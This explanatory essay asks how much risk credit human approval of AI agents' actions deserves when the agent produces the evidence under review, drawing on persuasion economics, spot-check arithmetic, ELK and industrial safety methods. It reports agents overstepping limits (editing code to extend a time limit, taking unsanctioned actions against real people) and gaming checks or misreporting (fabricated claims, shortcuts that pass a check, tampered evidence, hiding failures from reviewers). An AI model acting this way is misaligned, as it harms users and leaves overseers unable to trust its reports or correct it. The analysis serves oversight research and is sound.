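# Does human approval count as a safety control when AI agents produce the evidence reviewed?

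## What a human sign-off does and how an agent's evidence enters it

A human sign-off is a person's decision to approve or refuse something before it takes effect. Organisations have long required sign-offs on payments, building plans and software changes. They now also use them to control AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a command line or email. Engineers and lawmakers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". In a risk assessment, the assessor counts the sign-off as a safeguard and rates the danger as smaller because of it. The size of that reduction is the safeguard's *risk credit*, and the danger that remains is the *residual risk*.

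It is difficult to decide how much credit a sign-off should get as a safety control because the *reviewer*, the person who gives or refuses it, often learns what the agent did from the agent. People also describe their own work when they seek approval for it, but an agent can produce more material in an hour than its reviewer can read in a day, and often nobody else has watched it work.

### A coding agent asks for approval

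Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up the web page where a firm's customers read their invoices. The agent works for forty minutes, then asks her to approve a change to the live system. It has removed a check that stopped one customer from opening another customer's invoices. It did this because the check was slow, not out of malice. The approval screen shows the changed code, some test results, a summary, and an account of the steps the agent took. The engineer can find two more sources if she looks for them.

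| Material | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|
| Changed code | The agent wrote it. Separate software lists every line that changed. |
| Test results | A test server produced the passes and failures. The agent chose which tests to run and wrote some of them. |
| Summary | The agent wrote it and selected what to mention. |
| Account of the steps | The agent wrote it afterwards. |
| Log of commands (not on the screen) | A separate recorder on the firm's server. |
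| Original request (not on the screen) | The engineer wrote it. |

The code, test results, summary and account are all *agent-made evidence*, meaning material that an AI wrote, selected, summarised or could have altered. A summary from a second AI model would also count. If the agent under review cannot write to the log, the log is *independent evidence*, meaning material whose content that agent could not influence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, recommends this separation, along with monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs.

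Some agent-made evidence is weaker than other kinds. The code is what will run, so it can't be a false description of the change, though it can be hard to read. The summary is a claim about the code, and it can mislead even when it is true. "Simplified the invoice query; all 212 tests pass" could be accurate even if none of the 212 tests checks whether a user can open someone else's invoice. There are formal results on how much a careful reader can infer from evidence that an interested party selected, and some of them are discouraging.

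In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations, describes a court case in which independent evidence exposed problems with AI-generated transcripts. One side in *Arbuckle v Tanner* had filed the transcripts, which carried a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. They then contacted the transcriber, who had neither made nor certified the filed documents. Reading the filed transcripts more closely would probably not have revealed these problems.

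### Four objects of approval

Human approval can refer to different events. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect a final product, and that the person sees different information in each case.

The narrowest thing a human can approve is a **single action**. Earlier in 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Software now makes that decision by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though users can switch to another mode. A user who approves each request sees the exact command when refusing it is easiest, but sees little of what came before, so they may not notice that a harmless-looking command completes a harmful sequence. Users also receive a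 great many requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Approving a **plan** means fewer interruptions, but a plan is a forecast. The invoice agent's plan might have included "optimise the query" without mentioning the check, because the agent only found the check halfway through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent can depart even from explicit limits. When the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

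Reviewers can examine a **finished product** at leisure, but it may not show how the agent produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The laboratory's scientists found the error only when they reviewed the procedure. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies.

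The broadest thing a human signs off on is a **safety conclusion** about an AI system, for instance that a new model is safe enough to release. A manager approves the conclusion, but AI agents may have written and run the tests behind it and drafted the report. A mistaken approval affects everything the system goes on to do, rather than a single command. Refusing approval may delay a product by months, which puts the reviewer under much more pressure than approving a command does.

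### When a sign-off stops harm

The engineer can keep the invoices private only if she looks at the evidence, the evidence shows that the check is missing, she understands what that means, and she can block the change in time.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew a similar list from philosophy, law and psychology in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person's oversight reduces risk only if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control and intentions affect whether the engineer looks at the evidence at all. Someone with a deadline may not want to find a problem, and someone with a dull enough task cannot keep her mind on it. Approval without an examination that could have led to refusal is *rubber-stamping*, whatever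 the reason.

The deleted check appears in the list of changed lines but not in the summary, so whether the evidence reveals the problem depends on which of them the screen shows. In the experiment behind *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from simply giving reviewers the evidence. The paper also warns that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag.

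Giving reviewers more evidence does not guarantee that they will understand it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone who wanted to check how they reached the answer had to read a 7,230-word log. A complete record of forty minutes of coding would be far longer.

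Sign-off requires that a refusal can stop the action. This condition is not always met, though designers might take it for granted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about something irreversible it has already done. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four publicly available workflows built with the automation tool n8n went ahead with the protected action after the person had pressed "Reject". The version a person approves may also differ from the version that is used. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who said he had found the invented citations in an AI-written draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft went to the court.

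### Catch rate and the reduction in risk

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. One minus the catch rate is the *unsafe approval rate*. If the agent makes *N* harmful requests a year and each would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss is

*N* × *L* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

where *c* is the catch rate and *s* is the share of refusals that really stop the action. With working software *s* is close to 1, and the catch rate settles the matter. The existence of an approval step has no term of its own. A step with a catch rate of zero leaves the loss where it was.

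The catch rate is in turn the chance that the reviewer looks, times the chance that the evidence then shows the problem, times the chance that she then understands it and refuses. If each chance is 80 per cent, the catch rate is about 51 per cent. If she looks at only one request in five, better evidence cannot raise the catch rate above 20 per cent.

Human review can miss most dangerous commands. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, it stopped 13.6 per cent of them, while an *automated checker*, software that allows or blocks an agent's actions, stopped 89 per cent. The figures come from Anthropic, which published them when it made the checker the default. Both arrangements had a safeguard in place, so the presence of a safeguard doesn't show how many dangerous commands will be stopped.

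A single catch rate can still mislead because it counts all harmful requests equally. A reviewer who refuses nine trivial errors and approves the invoice leak scores 90 per cent. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless, so the rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests she refuses. Separate catch rates for two safeguards also don't show how many harmful requests get past both. Suppose the automated checker and the engineer each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same requests, and then one in ten gets past both. The difference comes from *dependence*, the degree to which one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely.

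### Other purposes of approval

Organisations also seek approval for purposes that have little to do with catching errors, and an approval step can serve those purposes well without stopping anything.

One purpose of a human sign-off is to establish who is responsible for the result, but firms can do that without requiring approval at each step. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that whoever deployed an agent there answers for an outage it causes, whether or not anyone approved the particular step. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted (The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). Passi and Singh warn, however, that users become "moral crumple zones", people placed to absorb the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing.

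Approval also expresses what the user wants. When an agent asks which of two flights to book, neither choice is an error, and the user's answer gives the agent permission to book. Vendors tend to conflate this kind of approval with safety. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the system asks before taking consequential actions. But a user can consent to a purchase without being able to tell that the shop is fraudulent.

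The prospect of review may also deter careless work, which would lower *N* in the formula above without changing *c*. Deterrence plausibly works on the people who set agents up, but it may not work on the agents, which Brandwine observes do not fear losing a job or going to jail. Agents do respond to training, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how that could backfire. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a system may come to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a possible loop and do not report observing it.

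### Three views of how much credit approval deserves

The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance treat **human approval as an indispensable last barrier**. They tell organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and they count human oversight among the "essential prerequisites" for using agents. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The best argument for this position is that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge the specific action, such as a deletion or payment, before it becomes irreversible. A person may also know things about the business that no log or test contains.

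The best recent support for the view comes from an incident in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and pressed for its acceptance, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was also judging a stranger's code, which invites more suspicion than the work of one's own, usually reliable, agent. AISI itself discovered the incident because its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The case shows that a human reviewer can stop a harmful action, but not how often reviewers do so. The agencies recommend approval together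 with many other layers and give no figure for how often it works.

**Approval deserves little or no credit and may do harm.** In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that most research finds people unable to perform the oversight reliably, and that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" and help to legitimise flawed systems. Brandwine similarly says that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

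The more serious charge is false security, and simple arithmetic supports it. If a firm doubles the agent's dangerous powers because "a human approves everything", any catch rate below 50 per cent leaves it with more expected harm than before. If it multiplies them by five, the catch rate must exceed 80 per cent to reduce expected harm. But Green's evidence mostly concerns officials and judges who receive a score or a recommendation. An engineer who can read the code and run her own tests has more information than they do. Brandwine offers long experience and a comparison with emergency-room alarms, but no measurements.

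Mitchell and colleagues offer a mechanism for the second view. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less ready to step in when it fails. They argue that with agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their work is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from programmers' own reports. Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference shows that the task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. The paper has a stronger reply to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem.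 It points out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session.

**How much credit approval gets as a safety control should depend on its measured performance.** Hopkins would return any risk assessment that says only "human review" and ask whether reviewers catch realistic failures under the conditions in which they work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. The evidence it proposes includes how long reviewers take, how often they refuse, and whether they notice deliberately incorrect proposals, which testers block before they can take effect. Green partly shares this view, since he wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

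Mitchell and colleagues do too when they propose remedies. They want to plant known errors in agents' output, check whether review time stays flat as the work grows more complex, and compare agents' summaries with raw logs. They concede that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Their paper therefore supports the second view for approval as organisations mostly practise it now, and the third view for what approval could become.

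In practice, the second and third views disagree less than it seems, because an untested sign-off earns no credit under either. The third view is also compatible with requiring approval, as the first view does, since Hopkins says he would be more concerned if people were not involved. A firm can require the engineer's signature and still give it no credit until it has measured how well the sign-off works.

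It is harder to know which failures the catch rate would cover, because testers can plant only errors they have thought of. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and keeps its failures there. A catch rate from tests with honest mistakes, like the missing invoice check, would be very little help in estimating how often a reviewer would catch that agent's failures.

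## What a reviewer can learn from evidence chosen by the party seeking approval

Economists have studied how much a careful reader can learn from evidence chosen by a party that benefits from one particular decision. The best-known answer, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is discouraging for the reader.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why, and she updates her beliefs without error.

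In the case of approvals, the agent is the prosecutor, the reviewer is the judge, and the investigation is the set of tests the agent runs, each of which returns "pass" or "fail". The agent "wants" approval only in the sense that it scores higher in the model when the reviewer approves. Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests are safe, and that the reviewer approves any request she thinks is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. She would refuse all 100 without evidence, and approve the 30 safe ones with perfect tests.

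The agent does best with tests that pass all 30 safe requests and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The reviewer knows the tests are this lenient, but a request that passes is still 50 per cent likely to be safe, so she approves all 60. The other 40 fail, and she correctly refuses them.

The tests have not made the reviewer right more often. If she had refused every request, she would have been right about 70 of them. With the tests, she is right about 30 approvals and 40 refusals, which is also 70. But the unsafe approval rate has risen from zero to 43 per cent, although no test result was false. The invoice agent's 212 passing tests, none of which tried to open another customer's invoice, could be part of a suite like this.

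The agent can't get more than 60 approvals, because the reviewer's beliefs must average out to the true share of safe requests (60 per cent of requests at even odds, and 40 per cent at zero, average 30 per cent). If the tests passed any more unsafe requests, a pass would fall below even odds and she would refuse everything. In general, if a share *p* of requests is safe and the reviewer demands a probability *t* that is higher than *p*, the largest share of unsafe requests that the agent can get approved is

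*p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*))

A reviewer who demands 90 per cent instead of 50 cuts this share from 3/7 to 1/21, or about three of the 70 unsafe requests. That is much safer, but by her own standards she still does no better than if she refused everything. Demanding 90 per cent means she considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the harm from the three or so bad approvals cancels out the benefit of the 30 good ones.

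Real requests often bundle several matters, which can help the reviewer a little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows a list of yes-or-no facts and a person who must guess each one. The person scores a point for each correct guess, and the AI scores a point each time the person guesses "yes". If the facts are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the person no better off than guessing unaided. If they are related, the person may gain, but never more than half the distance between her unaided score and a perfect one. An engineer who would judge eight parts of a ten-part change correctly on her own could therefore reach nine at most.

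### When almost every request is safe

Most of what a useful coding agent asks for is harmless, so 30 per cent is too low a share of safe requests to assume for everyday approvals. Suppose instead that 97 per cent are safe. A reviewer who approves any request at least as likely to be safe as harmful will then approve everything without looking at the evidence. Informative tests could only reduce the number of approvals the agent gets, so its best policy is to reveal nothing. Out of 1,000 requests, the reviewer approves all 30 harmful ones.

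The reviewer's catch rate is then zero, although 97 per cent of her decisions are correct and she has made no mistake in reasoning. In the earlier example, the agent's reports exposed 40 of the 70 unsafe requests because the agent had to give her a reason to approve the others. She doesn't need such a reason when the track record is good.

The reviewer can get evidence from such an agent only if she will refuse requests that come without any. When 97 per cent of requests are safe, refusing them makes sense only if she considers a wrongful approval more than about 32 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If she considers it 99 times as bad, she must be 99 per cent sure that a request is safe before she approves it, and the agent must reveal enough that only a third of the harmful requests get through. A ratio of 99 to 1 seems modest for the deletion of a customer database, but a reviewer with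 a deadline may act as though it were much lower.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The model assumes that the agent and the reviewer want different things. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) notes that if they wanted the same thing, the agent would do best by revealing everything it knew. Training can push agents to seek approval for its own sake, even though developers don't set out to build them that way.

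*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Small language models played the prosecutor and another model played the juror. The training reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per simulated trial to more than six. The same models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the researchers had not trained them to do. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

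The models were small and the jury included no humans, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a commercial coding agent would fabricate a test result. They do show that an ordinary-looking reward can produce opposed aims. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about training on the judgements of people who see only part of what an agent did. In its examples, the evaluator sees only a log of the agent's commands, and training can favour an agent that makes its results look better than they are.

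The model also assumes that the reviewer knows how the agent produces its reports. If she instead takes every pass as proof of safety, the agent can report a pass every time. She then approves all 100 requests in the first example, including the 70 unsafe ones, and would have done far better with no evidence.

Most reviewers fall somewhere in between, with some experience of how earlier reports turned out. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who estimates the prosecutor's reporting rule from a limited number of past cases. When the judge is slightly uncertain, the prosecutor reveals more than in the standard model, presumably because he needs a margin of safety to look credible in a small sample. This gives reviewers a reason to check afterward whether the requests they approved were safe.

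Finally, the agent must be **committed to its reporting rule**. A prosecutor who could say anything after seeing the result would always say "guilty". Kamenica and Lin show that the judge would then ignore him and always acquit. A reviewer who ignores the agent in the same way refuses every request if 30 per cent are safe. But if 97 per cent are safe, she approves every request, so the agent's lack of commitment doesn't protect her from approving the unsafe ones.

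AI agents may be more committed to a fixed way of reporting than human prosecutors are, because a developer trains a model once and then runs it on many requests. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human preferences turns a model's reports into a fixed persuasive policy. That is plausible for a single version of a model, but its reports may still vary with its instructions and the task.

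An agent can get the same approvals with only partial commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a report that sometimes follows an official rule and is sometimes whatever an interested party wants, and the reader can't tell which. Suppose a test server gives accurate results, but the agent can replace any result with a pass in 3/7 of cases. The reviewer then sees the same 60 passes as before, half of them unsafe, and approves them all.

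### Honest mistakes

An agent may often simply be wrong. The table covers 100 requests, 30 of them safe, and compares the other cases with an agent that reports everything it knows but misses one in ten unsafe requests.

| Evidence and reviewer | Unsafe requests approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, careful reviewer | 0 | 70 |
| Agent's best tests, careful reviewer | 30 | 70 |
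| Every request reported as a pass, naive reviewer | 70 | 30 |
| Honest agent that misses one unsafe request in ten | 7 | 93 |
| Complete and accurate evidence | 0 | 100 |

Honesty matters even more when harmful requests are rare. If 30 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the honest agent flags 27 of them, while the agent that seeks approval flags none. A reviewer who sees only a long run of passes can't easily tell which agent produced them.

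The engineer with the invoice page could ask the agent whether its claims are true, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this has limits. They took fabricated claims from their models' arguments and asked the models whether each was an accurate fact about the case. The models failed to recognise some of their own fabrications, and they missed more after further training in persuasion. They also did worse when asked in the middle of the trial instead of separately. Some fabrications were therefore closer to honest error than to deceit, even though a reward for persuasion had produced them. This is a reason for the engineer to put her questions to a fresh session or, better, to check the code.

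### When silence gives the agent away

An older result is much more encouraging. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If there is no label, she assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but not misreport them. Economists call this effect "unravelling".

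Suppose a firm requires ten security tests for every change, and the agent can withhold results but not alter them. If a change passes all ten, the agent will show all ten results. If it passes nine, the agent will show those nine, because showing fewer would lead the reviewer to assume more failures. The same reasoning applies to any lower number of passes, so a reviewer who treats every missing result as a failure learns which tests the change passed.

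Grossman's result differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's, even though their prosecutor also has to tell the truth, because Grossman's seller already knows how many apples are in the box, while the prosecutor decides what anyone will find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but their prosecutor can avoid producing such evidence. A rule that an agent must report all its test results has the same gap if the agent also picks the tests. It would be better for the firm to pick the tests and refuse any request that arrives without the results.

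Unravelling fails in several other situations that are common in approvals:

- **The reviewer can't check the claim.** Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. "Test 14 passed on this version of the code" is like the oranges, and "this change is safe" is like the doctor's boast.
- **The reviewer can't tell that something is missing.** Milgrom points out that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the agent might never have run a test, silence about the test proves little.
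- **There is too much to read.** If the buyer can take in only *k* facts, Milgrom shows that the salesman may report the *k* most favourable. An agent that ran forty tests and has room for five on the approval screen can do likewise. The reviewer can infer that the other 35 results are no better than the worst one she sees, but not how bad they are.
- **The reviewer is too trusting.** Unravelling only works if she assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

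People are too trusting of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. In theory, senders should reveal any number from 2 upwards, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. Senders revealed a 4 or a 5 more than 90 per cent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 per cent of the time. Withholding a 2 made sense because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average when the sender said nothing.

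Receivers improved when they learned the true number after every round. When players got no feedback and kept the same role, neither receivers nor senders showed a statistically significant improvement over 45 rounds. A person who approves an agent's requests all day also keeps the same role, and may not learn for months that an approval was a mistake. But she can follow a written rule to refuse incomplete requests, and the players had no such rule.

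### Independent spot checks

A firm can also gather evidence that the agent had no part in choosing. Suppose it has someone examine a random 5 per cent of the agent's acts using independent logs, and the examiner recognises a harmful act 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching any one harmful act is then 5 per cent of 80 per cent, or 4 per cent.

The picture is better if the agent misbehaves repeatedly. Call the share of acts checked *q* and the detection rate *d*. A harmful act escapes with probability 1 − *qd*. If the checks succeed or fail independently of one another, all of *n* harmful acts escape with probability (1 − *qd*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is

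1 − (1 − *qd*)^*n*

If each harmful act has an independent 4 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one of fifty is noticed is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87 per cent. This arithmetic underlies the argument some AI developers make in their risk assessments that repeated misconduct would be noticed.

A firm can catch at least one harmful act without preventing most of the harm. If it shuts the agent down at the first catch, on average about 21 of the fifty harmful acts still go through when it checks acts before they take effect, and about 22 when it checks afterwards. That reduction may be good enough for small errors that the firm can reverse.

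Sampling gives little protection against a single irreversible act. With *n* = 1, the formula gives a 4 per cent chance of detection, and later checks cannot restore a deleted database or recall leaked invoices. Sensible firms will therefore check every irreversible act beforehand and sample the rest, although even a firm that examined every act beforehand would miss one harmful act in five.

The 87 per cent figure also requires that the agent cannot predict which acts the firm will check, and that the checks do not all miss the same type of harm. If the examiner always misses one type, an agent that causes only that type can do so fifty times without being caught.

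### The tampered camera

All these remedies need some evidence that the agent can't control. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case with none. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge a plan by what the AI predicts the camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

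In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a pass at least raised the chance of safety from 30 to 50 per cent. But if the tampering is perfect, the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the owner learns nothing from it. Careful viewing doesn't help, and neither does a spot check that relies on the same camera.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, perhaps pointed at one another, but don't want to rely on this. A sufficiently capable system might defeat all the sensors, and they consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors as protection from one's own AI. They want a method that would work even in the worst case, though they don't estimate how likely that case is.

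One proposal is to ask the AI about the tampering. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, so it has information that the owner lacks. One could train it to answer questions using simple cases in which people are sure of the truth, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But two ways of answering would do equally well in training. The AI might translate its information into human terms, as the owner wants, or it might report what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers when people can see what happened, but different answers when tampering has misled them. If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour an AI that reports what they believe.

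*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, narrows the task to distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. For the invoice page, the corresponding question is whether customers' invoices are still private. An agent that had learned to report what the engineer believes would answer yes whenever the evidence on her screen had already convinced her that they were.

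## How other safety fields decide whether to credit a human check

Other industries faced a simpler version of this problem long before AI agents existed, in which a person has to catch a failure that may have corrupted the information they rely on. Chemical engineers, nuclear risk analysts and financial auditors have written rules for when such a person counts as a safeguard. They did not write these rules for AI agents, so applying them to an agent's requests is an extrapolation.

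### Process safety and the operator's alarm

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots often use *layer of protection analysis* to decide whether an installation is safe enough. They estimate the frequency of an event that could start an accident, then multiply it by each safeguard's chance of failing. Suppose the level gauge on a petrol tank sticks once every ten years, and an operator who gets a separate alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten. The tank then overflows about once a century.

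Process safety assessments usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten. INERIS, a French institute for industrial risk, cites this figure from the standard EN 61511-3 in the guide to its Omega 20 method. The process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) use the same value in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. The resulting tenfold reduction in risk is normally also the most credit an alarm response can get. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that a company claiming more has to manage the alarm, the equipment and the operator's response as a formal safety system.

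A human check earns credit only under strict conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires every layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable. A group of regulators and industry representatives wrote it after petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

An effective protection layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, so an alarm without an operator and a working valve is only part of a layer. Bridges and colleagues add up the minutes an operator needs to notice the alarm, decide and act, and compare the total with the time left before the accident becomes unavoidable. They allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one, provided the operator has a written troubleshooting guide. If the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, they give no credit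 and class the case as "beyond LOPA" (layer of protection analysis).

The independence requirement applies to the operator's information as well as to the operator. If the accident starts because the tank gauge has failed, the company gets no credit for an alarm that comes from the same gauge. The operator who controls the filling may still get credit for responding to a separate high-level alarm. But if the accident starts because that operator forgot to stop the flow, the company may get no credit for the same person responding to a later alarm. Bridges and colleagues rule out this credit because the tiredness, distraction or faulty instructions behind the first error may still be present. INERIS ends the assessment as soon as it finds that either the operator or the equipment they use depends on the cause of the accident.

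INERIS also gives a human safeguard less credit when the operator's information is poor. An assessor starts from a confidence level of 2, meaning a hundredfold reduction in risk, and subtracts points for weaknesses in detection, diagnosis and action. If the operator has to pick the warning out from a lot of other information, the assessor subtracts two points, which leaves a confidence level of zero even if the operator would have responded well to a clear warning.

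The third condition, auditability, means the company keeps checking that the safeguard still works. When the safeguard is a person, this includes watching them perform the task in exercises. Occasional, unscheduled checks of the storage area receive no credit.

### What the alarm rules imply for the invoice page

Under these rules, the engineer's approval of the coding agent's change would earn no credit if she read only the agent's summary. The summary comes from the agent that removed the access check, so it is like an alarm from the stuck gauge. The log on the firm's server is independent of the agent, but an analyst couldn't count it if the engineer could choose whether to read it.

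The list of changed lines is better because separate software produces it. She still has to find one deleted check among the other changes, and INERIS's method deducts two points for that sort of detection problem. She also has to realise that the deletion exposes customers' invoices, though nobody has told her to look for that. This is close to the novel diagnosis that Bridges and colleagues exclude.

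A narrower approval could qualify. For example, the firm could run a separate program that raises an alarm whenever a change removes an access check, and instruct reviewers in writing to refuse such changes. The engineer would then have a set response to a specific alarm, and the firm could test how reliably she follows it.

Bridges and colleagues report tests of this kind at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer gave an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, which covered twelve alarms. Their average response time was between 2 and 7 minutes, depending on the alarm, and they had at least 10 minutes to respond.

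The tests did not measure whether operators would notice an alarm, because the card told them it had sounded. Most alarms were also tested only five or ten times. With no failures in five tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent takes 29 tests without a failure. The companies believe they can pool results from similar tasks, and treating all 98 tests as one sample would lower the upper limit to about 3 per cent.

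The same calculation applies to a firm that wants to claim a one-in-ten failure rate for its reviewers. The reviewers would have to refuse all 29 realistic harmful requests in a test, or all but a few of a larger set.

### Nuclear power and dependent failures

Process safety analysts usually treat independence as yes-or-no, but nuclear risk analysts have a way to give partial credit. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) contains five formulas for the chance that a person fails at a task after an earlier task has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces them.

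Here, *p* is the chance that the reviewer would approve a harmful request if her failures were independent of the agent's. The last two columns show the share of all requests that would be both harmful and approved, assuming that one request in 100 is harmful and that each harmful request counts as the earlier failure.

| Dependence | Chance of approving a harmful request | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 10% |
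|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 1 in 660 | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If *p* is 1 per cent, an assessor who wrongly assumed independence would therefore understate the residual risk about sixfold at low dependence and fiftyfold at high dependence. At complete dependence, the sign-off does not reduce the risk.

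Yang and Park show that all five formulas have the same form,

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In a share *a* of cases, the reviewer is certain to fail because the agent did. In the rest, she fails at her usual rate.

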